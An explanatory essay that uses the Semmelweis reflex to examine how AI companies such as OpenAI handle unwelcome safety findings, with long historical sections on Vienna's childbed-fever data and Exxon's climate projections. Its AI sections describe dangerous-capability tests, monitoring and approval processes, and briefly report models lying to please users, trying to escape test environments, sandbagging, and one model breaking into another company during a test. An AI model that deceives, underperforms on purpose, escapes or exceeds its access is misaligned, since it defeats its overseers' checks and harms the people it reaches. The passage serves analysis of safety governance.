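# The Semmelweis reflex and how AI companies respond to unwelcome safety findings

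## The Semmelweis reflex and how AI companies test their own models

The Semmelweis reflex is the tendency to reject new evidence because it contradicts settled belief. It is named after Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna who found in 1847 that far fewer women died of childbed fever when doctors disinfected their hands. According to the medical history *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, his colleagues often preferred their own theories to the finding. People now apply the term outside medicine to almost any expert or institution that seems to refuse an unwelcome fact. Companies that build advanced AI are an obvious candidate because their own staff test new models for dangers, and the results are sometimes ones the company would rather not have.

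The term appeared long after the events in Vienna. It is usually traced to *The Game of Life* (1979), by the psychologist Timothy Leary and the novelist Robert Anton Wilson, but accounts differ on which of them wrote the definition. An Ohio State University web page (2016) treats the book as Wilson's and credits Leary with the definition, while other accounts treat the book as Leary's and credit Wilson. Bibliographies list the book under Leary's name and its chapter on Semmelweis under Wilson's, so Wilson more likely wrote the definition. It is satirical and describes mob behaviour among primates in which "a discovery of important scientific fact is punished".

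That definition is about punishing discoverers, but the meaning has since drifted. ExP Platform's *The Semmelweis Reflex*, a web page on results that contradict strongly held beliefs, describes a reflex-like rejection of new knowledge and leaves out the mob. The medical paper *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis* uses the term even more loosely, to mean a tendency to keep to established norms and resist ideas that challenge them. All of this is popular usage. Psychologists have no standard scale or test for a Semmelweis reflex, though they do for some similar biases, so nobody can look up how common or strong it is.

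Still, anyone who uses the term seriously claims that a person rejected evidence at once, and that they did so because it conflicted with a belief, without weighing it. Speed alone proves little, since a reviewer can be right to throw out a test after ten seconds if the tester ran it on the wrong model. The claim about cause is the important one, but it is hard to check from outside because someone who rejects a result by reflex can give the same reason as someone who rejects it after careful thought, usually that the method was poor.

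### Where safety findings come from

A safety finding is a test result, observation or analysis suggesting that an AI model, or the way a company runs it, could cause serious harm. Many such findings come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it conducts them in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates possible danger. Slower studies can follow, including laboratory experiments and assessments by outside specialists. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

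Testers try to see what a determined attacker would see, so they use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Even so, OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the ability. High scores are also uncertain, because the automated tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, notes that passing some of them does not establish that a model has the ability. Both cautions are reasonable, but together they leave room for people to doubt almost any result they dislike, whether high or low.

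Red-teaming is less formal. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults, for instance by looking for wordings that get past its refusals. They may also attack the safeguards around the model, for example by playing a hostile AI agent to see whether the monitoring catches them.

Other tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. OpenAI's examples of bad signs include a model lying to please a user and a model trying to escape the closed environment it runs in. One problem with these tests is that a model may behave differently under test than in real use. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging.

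Finally, companies monitor models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. When they flag suspicious activity, automated investigators examine the model's actions and available reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

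Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, for the technology site The Next Web, that monitoring was not running on the OpenAI model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A mistaken belief about a model can thus keep monitoring from producing a finding at all. This is a failure, but it does not fit the definition of the reflex very well, since nobody had any evidence to reject.

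### Thresholds, and why a result is unwelcome

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which test results require which safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a stated response. OpenAI adopted its first framework in December 2023. Anthropic and Meta also have frameworks, and OpenAI drew partly on Meta's when it chose which dangers to track. OpenAI later wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules.

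In the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three fields, with two thresholds in each.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
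| Cybersecurity | The model automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws of practical importance | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer at every researcher's side | The model fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months |
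| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and, for the first two fields, add safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

To judge whether a model has crossed one of these lines, OpenAI weighs the scores together with everything else it knows, including how robust the test was. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* applied that reasoning to Astra, a model then in development. By September, in *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. This approach matters because it places the burden of proof on those who want to proceed,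 whereas requiring positive proof of danger would let the company disregard every doubtful result.

Some findings concern risks for which a company has set no threshold. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it moved political persuasion out of the framework, saying it did not fit these criteria. Its later governance document covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls that work exploratory. A tester with a worrying result on persuasion would therefore have much less policy to cite than a colleague with an equally worrying one on hacking.

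The last row of the table shows most of the reasons a result is unwelcome. A High result can delay a release until the safeguards are ready. Those safeguards require money and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A Critical result can halt training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

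Release schedules make the Semmelweis reflex harder to diagnose. A manager with a release date has a reason to hope that a bad result is wrong, even without any prior opinion about the model's safety. Rejecting a result because it threatens the schedule is different from the reflex, which concerns conflict with existing beliefs, though the same person may often have both motives.

### From the tester to the board

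Suppose that a tester at OpenAI sees a new model, given only a goal, break into a well-defended practice network. The finding would be handled through the process in the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it would revise.

A tester can dismiss a finding before reporting it. The practice network may have had a vulnerability that its builders overlooked, or the model's training data may have included the solution. Good testers check for such mistakes before they alarm anyone, and they will rightly drop some results at this stage. But a tester may also assume there was a mistake and drop a result without checking.

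If the result survives, it goes to the head of the team. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) cites a job listing that made OpenAI's head of preparedness responsible for the framework's technical strategy and execution. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that it still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Whoever does the work, the test scores and any "noteworthy observations" go into a Capabilities Report. Someone has to decide what is noteworthy, and an odd result can be left out at this stage, or reduced to a caveat in the middle of a long document, without anyone having judged it false.

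The report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. It can also ask for a deeper study, which a surprising result may need but which also delays the answer. If the automated scores stayed below their warning levels, the group can instead decide that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI's executives appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

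If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. If satisfied, it recommends release. A company can therefore fully accept a finding without changing the launch date, and there is nothing wrong with that if the safeguards work.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The executives can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster" (the framework's word). A finding can therefore fail to affect a release in a different way, because an executive may believe all of it and release the model anyway. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledges this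 publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) dates the committee's announcement to May 2024 and describes it as overseeing major model releases. The committee can demand reports, review decisions and, where necessary, have the board reverse them. These powers are strong on paper, but in practice the committee depends on what the executives send it and on knowing what else to request. If a result was reduced to a caveat three steps earlier, the committee has little to ask about.

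There are ways around this chain. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, or request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. The group can fast-track a report in an emergency. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that places four outside organisations within the company to examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it was still writing the framework for this when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026.

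Suppose the hypothetical finding has no effect, and the company releases the model on schedule with no new safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may have found a genuine flaw in the test. The result may never have got past the Capabilities Report. The chief executive may have believed it and judged the release worth the risk. Or somebody with the power to act may have read the first page, thought the model could not possibly do such a thing, and stopped reading. Only the last case is the Semmelweis reflex, but an outsider may not be able to tell the four apart.

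## Why Vienna's doctors rejected Semmelweis

The hospital's monthly figures survive, and so do many of the objections that Semmelweis's critics wrote down, so we can check how good his evidence was at each point and how good their reasons were for doubting it. Most people who know the story, though, see it as a plain case of the reflex, in which he proved that doctors were infecting their patients and the doctors refused to believe him. The New York Review of Books finds in his life a lesson in how eminence and authority can "breed crass stupidity and bitter jealousy".

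### Two clinics in one hospital

The Vienna General Hospital had two free maternity clinics. From 1840, doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic, while midwives and their pupils staffed the Second. Women in both clinics died of childbed fever, an infection that sets in within days of giving birth. Semmelweis became assistant (roughly, chief resident) in the doctors' clinic in July 1846. He later published the births and deaths in each clinic. Dividing the deaths by the births gives these death rates.

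| Year | Doctors' clinic: deaths out of births | Midwives' clinic: deaths out of births |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 7.8% (237 of 3,036) | 3.5% (86 of 2,442) |
| 1842 | 15.8% (518 of 3,287) | 7.6% (202 of 2,659) |
| 1843 | 9.0% (274 of 3,060) | 6.0% (164 of 2,739) |
| 1844 | 8.2% (260 of 3,157) | 2.3% (68 of 2,956) |
| 1845 | 6.9% (241 of 3,492) | 2.0% (66 of 3,241) |
| 1846 | 11.4% (459 of 4,010) | 2.8% (105 of 3,754) |
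| All six years | 9.9% (1,989 of 20,042) | 3.9% (691 of 17,791) |

If women in the doctors' clinic had died at the same rate as those in the midwives' clinic, about 780 would have died in those six years instead of 1,989. The figures are not perfect. For example, Semmelweis's monthly tables add up to only 3,352 births in the doctors' clinic in 1846, which would put that year's death rate at 13.7%.

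The real gap was probably wider than the table shows. Stang, Standl and Poole reanalysed the data in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (2022). They point out that in bad months the doctors' clinic sent its sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against it. In May 1841 the clinic recorded only two deaths among 255 women, but Semmelweis estimated that it had transferred 60 to 80.

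The hospital assigned women to a clinic by the day they arrived. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, consider this close to a randomised trial. It fell short of one because women dreaded the doctors' clinic, and Stang and colleagues suspect that healthier women were better at timing their arrival to avoid it. Still, few doctors of the 1840s had a comparison nearly as good.

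The most popular of the usual explanations Semmelweis considered was that the atmosphere caused the fever. But both clinics had the same weather, and the fever did not keep to a season. In January, for instance, the doctors' clinic lost 20.8% of its patients in 1842 and 3.2% in 1847. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, notes that this did not refute the theory, because its defenders could reply that the atmosphere did harm only in combination with something local. Eduard Lumpe, who had worked in the same hospital, thought the difference between the clinics showed this.

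Crowding was easier to rule out. The midwives' clinic was more crowded, and Semmelweis found 24 months in which the doctors' clinic had fewer births than in its busiest month but a higher death rate. He also had women in the doctors' clinic give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the midwives' clinic, and asked the priest who brought the last rites to stop ringing his bell near the wards, in case fear was making the women ill. Neither change helped. According to an eyewitness report translated in Kadar and Croft's *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (2020), the hospital had made the two clinics swap wards before Semmelweis's time, and the high death rate moved with the doctors.

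Semmelweis got the idea that worked from the death of his friend Jakob Kolletschka, a professor who died on 13 March 1847 after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed much the same damage as those of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis reasoned that matter from a corpse had entered Kolletschka's blood through the cut, and that the same matter could enter a woman's blood through the injuries of childbirth. Doctors and medical students came to the maternity ward from the autopsy room with that matter on their hands, while student midwives did not attend autopsies.

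### The washings

In mid-May 1847, Semmelweis told everyone in the doctors' clinic to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients. He chose chlorine because, unlike ordinary soap, it removed the smell of the corpses.

| 1847 | Births | Deaths | Rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 311 | 10 | 3.2% | Franz Breit is assistant and rarely attends autopsies |
| February | 312 | 6 | 1.9% | |
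| March | 305 | 11 | 3.6% | Semmelweis takes over again on the 20th |
| April | 312 | 57 | 18.3% | Semmelweis dissects most mornings |
| May | 294 | 36 | 12.2% | Washing begins in mid-month |
| June | 268 | 6 | 2.2% | |
| July | 250 | 3 | 1.2% | |
| August | 264 | 5 | 1.9% | |
| September | 262 | 12 | 4.6% | Students wash carelessly |
| October | 278 | 11 | 4.0% | Staff examine a woman with an infected cancer |
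| November | 246 | 11 | 4.5% | The ward admits a woman with an infected knee |
| December | 273 | 8 | 2.9% | |

Semmelweis could not credit handwashing for the low death rates at the start of 1847, since nobody was washing yet. He attributed them to Breit, the assistant from October 1846 to March 1847, who had kept out of the autopsy room, as had his students. When Semmelweis came back, he dissected in the mornings and then examined every woman in labour. He concluded that he had himself infected many of the women who died that spring.

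In October, a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb lay in the bed where the doctors began their rounds. Eleven of the twelve women they examined after her caught the fever. Semmelweis revised his theory to include living patients as a source of the harmful matter, and made staff disinfect their hands before every examination. In 1848, the first full year of washing, 45 of 3,556 women in the doctors' clinic died, or 1.3%, the same rate as in the midwives' clinic.

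### The objection from chance

Johann Klein, the professor who ran the doctors' clinic, thought the fall in deaths was natural variation. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, said much the same in 1848, and called Semmelweis's observations "too volatile". They had a point, because the clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from 0.5% to 31% before the washing began. A doctor who saw only the figures for 1847 had no strong reason to change his mind. From January to March, without any washing, 27 of 928 women died, or 2.9%. In the seven months of washing that followed, 56 of 1,841 died, or 3.0%.

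The first announcement did not help Semmelweis's case because it exaggerated the fall in mortality. Ferdinand von Hebra, a friend of his who edited a Viennese medical journal, reported the discovery in December 1847 and claimed a fall from 18% to 2.45%. Kadar and Croft point out that he had treated April and May, two unusually deadly months, as typical of the period before handwashing. Even for the months he chose, Semmelweis's own counts give about 15% before and 3% after.

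Lynøe and colleagues also blame a misprint. One of Semmelweis's tables gives 912 births for February 1847 instead of 312, which lowers the death rate before handwashing from 7.8% to 5.6% and makes the improvement look small. They think the error strengthened Klein's doubts. But the table appeared in a book published in 1860, four years after Klein died, so the error could have influenced him only if it was already in earlier papers.

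By the end of 1848, variation in the fever was a much weaker objection. That year 45 women died in the doctors' clinic, compared with about 350 who would have died at the average rate of 1841 to 1846. It was the clinic's best year since 1822. Variation in the fever also didn't explain why the gap between the clinics had closed.

Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had watched the washings begin, published Semmelweis's results for 1848 in April 1849, although Lynøe and colleagues write that they remained unpublished until Semmelweis's book. The following year an editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* discussed Wieger's article and objected that epidemics of childbed fever were known for their "capricious and singular fluctuations". Kadar and Croft believe this was the main objection to Semmelweis in Europe. The fall in deaths after the washings began did not by itself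 prove that washing caused it. But the editorial was responding to a year and a half of results, and fluctuations were a reasonable explanation for only a few months of them. It proposed no other cause for the fall.

### The objection to the agent

Levy also argued that the trace of matter under a doctor's fingernails was too small to kill anyone. Nobody could see it, and Semmelweis himself could detect it only by smell. Kolletschka's death counted against this argument, since a single cut from a dirty scalpel had been enough to kill him. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* quotes Charles Meigs, an influential American obstetrician, who asked why a contagion would strike only women who were pregnant or had just given birth. The death of Kolletschka, a male professor, was a fair answer to that too.

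A stronger reason for doubt was that the clinical results, as Scholl observes, showed that washing worked but not why. For all anyone knew, the chlorine itself might have protected the women. In 1849 Semmelweis and a colleague tried to find out by putting infected matter into the wombs of nine rabbits that had recently given birth, and seven developed damage like that in the women. Friedrich Scanzoni, one of his fiercest critics, replied that such large doses would make any animal ill. Scholl considers this a reasonable objection and adds that Semmelweis apparently used no untreated rabbits for comparison. A second series in 1850, conducted by the professor Ernst Brücke, gave unclear results. Brücke advised Semmelweis to continue the trial on the ward, which he could not do because he no longer had one.

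### The single cause

In a lecture on 15 May 1850, Semmelweis claimed that every case of childbed fever came from decaying animal matter. Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, regards this claim as the central issue in the dispute. Doctors at the time defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage they found at autopsy. A disease defined this way can have many causes, just as a cough can. Their definition of childbed fever covered several different disorders, so under that definition Semmelweis's claim was false.

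Semmelweis made his claim true by redefining childbed fever in his book as the fever that follows when the body absorbs decaying animal matter. One early critic called this a verbal trick. It looked even more like one when Semmelweis explained why about 1% of women still died however carefully the staff washed. He attributed these deaths to tissue decaying inside the woman's own body, an explanation that had almost no evidence behind it and meant no case could count against his theory.

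Later doctors came to define infectious diseases by their causes, so Semmelweis was ahead of his critics in method. But his critics could not have known that, and he named the wrong cause, since bacteria produce the disease. Carter found no document showing that anyone in Europe between 1850 and 1861 accepted Semmelweis's claim that every case of childbed fever had the same cause. Doubt about that claim was the most reasonable of the objections, but it was not a reason to stop washing hands.

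In 1855 Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant, published a list of thirty possible causes of childbed fever, including emotional upset, mistakes in diet, chills and the pressure of milk. Infection from corpses was number 28, but *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) points out that Braun gave it nearly a third of his discussion. He accepted that washing could help against it but thought washing alone too unreliable. He wanted to forbid students to examine a woman on any day when they had touched a corpse, which was stricter than Semmelweis's rule.

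Braun also suggested that the germs of microscopic parasites might reach patients through the air. In his own book, Semmelweis called Braun's account a "chaos" and dismissed the germ idea without examining it. In the 1860s Braun urged a new assistant, Carl Mayrhofer, to look for the cause of the fever and offered to pay for the research himself. Mayrhofer found microorganisms in the discharges of more than a hundred patients.

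### Old news from Britain, and a long silence

Some doctors answered that Semmelweis had discovered nothing new. Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had blamed childbed fever on a "specific contagion" in 1795 and admitted carrying it to many women himself, according to an article in *Orvostörténeti közlemények 81* (1977), a Hungarian series on medical history. Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar case in Boston in 1843. James Young Simpson, in Edinburgh, saw no difference between Holmes's view and Semmelweis's.

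On the British theory, a doctor carried childbed fever from one woman who had it to another. Semmelweis thought that any decaying animal matter could cause it, including matter from the corpse of someone who had died of something else, such as cancer or a diseased knee. So a doctor who followed the British theory would take care after a case of childbed fever but might go straight from an ordinary autopsy to a delivery.

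Semmelweis was partly to blame for the confusion. Others announced his work for him. Hebra did so in 1847 and 1848, Wieger in April 1849, and the physician Joseph Skoda in a lecture at the Academy of Sciences in October 1849. The article *Ignaz Semmelweis*, which asks whether he was a victim of harassment, describes him as sulking and refusing to publish. It adds that his friends mentioned only corpses as a source of infection, which gave his critics an easy target. Kadar and Croft dispute part of this because Hebra and Wieger had both mentioned other sources. Skoda, whose announcement was the most prestigious, had not.

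Semmelweis's own papers began to appear in 1858, and his book came out in October 1860, dated 1861. For most of the 1850s, doctors in other countries could not read his full case. In the book's preface, he explained that he disliked controversy and had expected the truth to win in time. He learned of Levy's critique only in 1858, ten years after Levy wrote it. Critics were right to complain about the delay in publishing, but it does not excuse those in Vienna who could see the clinic's records for themselves.

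### Klein and the assistant's post

Klein could see the clinic's death rates, and he had more to lose than anyone else. In the 39 years before he became professor, the median yearly rate was 0.8%. He took over in 1823 and made dissecting corpses part of the teaching, and that year the rate was 7.5%. If Semmelweis was right, Klein's teaching had been killing patients for a quarter of a century. Klein also had the main say in who became his assistant, so Semmelweis's job depended on the man his finding most embarrassed. Testers at AI companies often depend in the same way on the people their findings most embarrass.

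The finding also came at a time when younger professors, among them Skoda and the pathologist Carl von Rokitansky, were trying to take influence away from Klein's generation. Jadraque and Carter, drawing on the historian Erna Lesky, argue that the younger professors used Semmelweis's success to discredit Klein without necessarily understanding or accepting his theory. In 1848, revolutions broke out in Vienna and Hungary. Klein was an Austrian with close ties to the ruling Habsburgs, and Semmelweis thought of himself as Hungarian.

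That year Skoda proposed that the medical faculty set up a commission to examine Semmelweis's results. The faculty agreed but left Klein off it. Klein protested, the ministry intervened, and the commission never started work, as Lynøe and colleagues recount. The commission was meant to look at women who had given birth in the street on their way to the hospital, because they rarely caught the fever. Semmelweis later asked for the records of these women, but the authorities refused.

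Semmelweis's term ended on 20 March 1849. A two-year extension was normal, and his predecessor Breit and successor Braun both received one. Skoda, Rokitansky and most of the faculty supported Semmelweis's application, but Klein chose Braun. Semmelweis then waited more than eighteen months for permission to teach as a private lecturer. He received it in October 1850, but only for "theoretical" obstetrics, and he left Vienna within days.

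Kadar and Croft cite archive documents in which Klein rejects the evidence because the fall in deaths might not have been due to handwashing. If he really thought the evidence was inconclusive, he should have welcomed an inquiry. He had some reason to doubt that this one would be neutral, since his rivals had proposed it and excluded him from it. But he could have asked for a different commission, and there is no sign that he did.

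### Those who accepted the washing

Several doctors took up the finding quickly, which suggests that the profession as a whole did not reject it by reflex. Hebra compared it to Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine. In Kiel, Gustav Adolf Michaelis introduced the washings after his assistant, Heinrich Schwartz, wrote to him about them. Schwartz told him that the improvement had followed the washing, but that one dared not say for certain that the washing had caused it. Believing Semmelweis could be devastating for a doctor. Michaelis became convinced that he had infected a cousin who died after he attended her, and in August 1848 he took his own life.

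Skoda and Rokitansky supported Semmelweis less fully than is usually claimed. After he left Vienna, neither mentioned him again in lectures or print, even when discussing childbed fever. In 1864 they advised on a new maternity hospital in Prague and blamed epidemics on miasma, or bad air, much as Braun did. They seem to have accepted his results and his claim to the job, but not his theory.

Meanwhile, Semmelweis's opponents kept up the handwashing he had introduced. Jadraque and Carter calculated that about 66 more women died in the doctors' clinic under Braun, from April 1849 to the end of 1853, than would have died at Semmelweis's average rate. At the clinic's 1846 rate, the excess would have been about 2,200. Braun said that he enforced the washing strictly, and these figures make that hard to doubt.

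Lynøe and colleagues disagree and describe the washing after Semmelweis as half-hearted. They point to 1854, when 400 of the 4,393 women in the doctors' clinic (9.1%) died. Jadraque and Carter's figures end in 1853, so both accounts may be right about the years they cover. But the death rate in the midwives' clinic in 1854 was 6.2%, its highest since 1842, so careless doctors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

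### What historians now make of it

Admirers have added a good deal to the heroic version. *Searching for Semmelweis* describes a Budapest exhibition with a quotation in which Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, gives Semmelweis the chief credit for it. Lister never said this, and he denied that Semmelweis had influenced him.

Scholars who have revised the story disagree about why Vienna's doctors rejected Semmelweis. Carter attributes the rejection to his claim that childbed fever had a single cause, and Parusniková takes a similar view in *Popperian methodology and the Semmelweis case*. Lynøe and colleagues reply that more damage came from the early publication of weak results and from the finding's implication that doctors had killed thousands of women.

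*Hempelian and Kuhnian approaches in the philosophy of medicine* (Gillies, 2005) applies Thomas Kuhn's ideas to Semmelweis's failure. Kuhn, a philosopher, argued that scientists work within a shared framework and tend to blame the researcher when a result does not fit it. Gillies thinks this explains the failure better than some of the outside causes people often cite. His account comes closest to the Semmelweis reflex because it makes conflict with settled belief the main cause. Doctors could hold such beliefs and still weigh the evidence. Levy and Braun both discussed it in detail, but their framework affected how much they thought it proved.

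Tulodziecki (2013) goes further in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, arguing that his failure to convince people is no puzzle because he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for. Following the historian Irvine Loudon, she holds that he announced two different "only causes" before arriving at his final one. Kadar and Croft reject this because he published no earlier versions and first spoke in public in May 1850. They are right about the dates, but doctors who relied on Skoda in 1849 heard about corpses, and a year later Semmelweis was telling them about all decaying matter and self-infection. To them, he must have seemed to be widening the theory to cover its exceptions.

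### How much of it was reflex

Doctors rejected Semmelweis's theory of a single cause mostly for good reasons, and they were right that he had not proved it. Politics and wounded pride mostly explain what happened to his job and to the commission. Klein's doubts may have been sincere, but they do not explain why he gave Braun an extension and refused one to Semmelweis.

The reflex is most plausible as an explanation for why some doctors refused to adopt the washing, because the evidence was strong by the end of 1848 and the remedy was a basin of chlorine solution. A doctor could doubt everything Semmelweis said about causes and still wash his hands, as Braun did. Lynøe and colleagues say that many others in Europe did the same. The Paris editorial is one possible example of the reflex. Another is Ede Flórián Birly, the professor of obstetrics in Pest, who kept blaming the bowels and never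 adopted the washings, although Semmelweis had lost only 8 of 933 patients to the fever in a hospital in the same city. Neither case is certain, since the editorial gave a reason and Birly may have had other reasons.

Reflex therefore explains the smallest part of the recorded opposition. It may have been more common among doctors who wrote nothing. Hebra's journal twice asked the heads of maternity hospitals to report whether handwashing worked for them, and Kadar and Croft know of no reply to either request. Some who didn't reply may have thought the idea ridiculous, but others may never have seen the journal, or may have started handwashing without telling anyone.

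## What makes a dismissal wrong

The hospital heads who never answered Hebra's journal are hard to judge because nobody knows what they did with the finding. AI companies' responses are hard to judge for the same reason, and also because anyone who alleges a dismissal has to show how much effect the finding warranted. A dismissal is any response that gives a finding less effect on belief or action than it warrants. People who invoke Semmelweis often skip the step of showing this because later medicine has shown that he was right about handwashing.

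The fair standard is what people could have known at the time. A finding is sound if its method supports its conclusion given that knowledge, whether or not events later confirm it. A company that ignores a well-run test has therefore dismissed a sound finding even if no harm follows, but the same is not true of one that rejects a badly run test, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

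### Five ways a finding can have no effect

In the earlier example, a tester sees a model break into a well-defended practice network. There are five ways the company could then end up releasing the model with no new safeguards.

| What happened to the finding | What the decision-maker thinks | Could it be the reflex? |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | Nothing, because nobody passed it on | No |
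| The decision-maker disbelieved it | The test was wrong | Yes |
| The decision-maker explained it as harmless | The model did break in, but that isn't dangerous | Yes |
| Other aims outweighed it | The danger is real, but the release matters more | No |
| The company hid it | The danger is real, and outsiders should not hear of it | No |

The Semmelweis reflex requires someone to have the evidence and reject what it implies. A chief executive who never saw the report did not reject it, and one who knowingly accepted the risk, or kept it secret, believed the report. Accepting or hiding the risk may well be worse than the reflex, because an executive who releases a model they believe to be dangerous does so deliberately, not because they misjudged a test. Calling that a reflex understates the executive's blame.

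A dismissal is harder to spot when the manager calls the finding harmless than when he disbelieves it, because he seems to accept the result. He agrees that the model broke into the practice network, then adds that the network had no human defenders or that only three of fifty attempts succeeded. Both points may be true and important. But if nobody thought human defenders mattered when the team designed the test, and the objection came up only after the model broke in, the manager probably started from the conclusion that the model is safe.

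A company can also keep a finding secret without dismissing it. For example, a company that learns its model can help make a pathogen has good reason to withhold the details, provided that it acts on what it knows.

Real cases often combine several responses, since people in the same company can react differently. The tester may believe the result, the head of research may not, and the press office may hide it. One response can also cause another. If a manager is known to scoff at alarming results, testers may stop sending them, and a later inquiry will find only that the manager never received a report.

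### Exxon's climate projections

The oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, is a good test case for these distinctions because many of its internal documents are now public. Journalists revealed in 2015 that its scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. For decades afterwards the company publicly cast doubt on the science, which at first sight looks like the reflex.

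In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined all sixteen warming projections they could find in the company's available documents from 1977 to 2003. The projections appeared in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that the company's own scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with the temperatures that followed, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for eighteen academic and government projections from roughly the same period.

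The later temperatures show that the projections were accurate. The agreement with outside scientists is better evidence that they were sound, because managers could have checked it at the time. A projection can also be sound but inaccurate. The earliest one, which the Exxon scientist James Black took from outside the company for a 1977 briefing, overestimated the warming and did worse than a forecast of no warming on both measures that Supran and colleagues used. But most of the scientific literature at the time also predicted warming, so an executive would still have been wrong to ignore the briefing.

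Black presented the findings to the corporation's Management Committee, and a 1982 briefing with another projection circulated widely among managers. The company's scientists did not dismiss the findings as wrong or harmless. The uncertainty in their projections was about 21% either way, compared with 16% for the independent ones, but they never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. They warned that it was "potentially catastrophic".

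In public, the company took a different position. A 1988 internal memo described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999, chief executive Lee Raymond said that climate projections were based on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a temperature difference of 1.3°C.

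Of the five responses, Exxon's is closest to believing a finding and hiding it, although anyone could read the five peer-reviewed papers. The company contradicted its scientists more than it silenced them. What the executives thought is less clear. The documents record what scientists told managers, and Raymond may sincerely have considered the models poor. In that case he disbelieved the finding, perhaps by reflex, while the company's scientists believed it. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is relevant to their interpretation of motives but does not affect the temperature comparison. But a strategy of stressing uncertainty works just as well if everyone who carries it out believes the science. Exxon is therefore a better comparison than Vienna for an AI company whose public statements are much less alarming than its internal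 test reports.

### When doubt is reasonable

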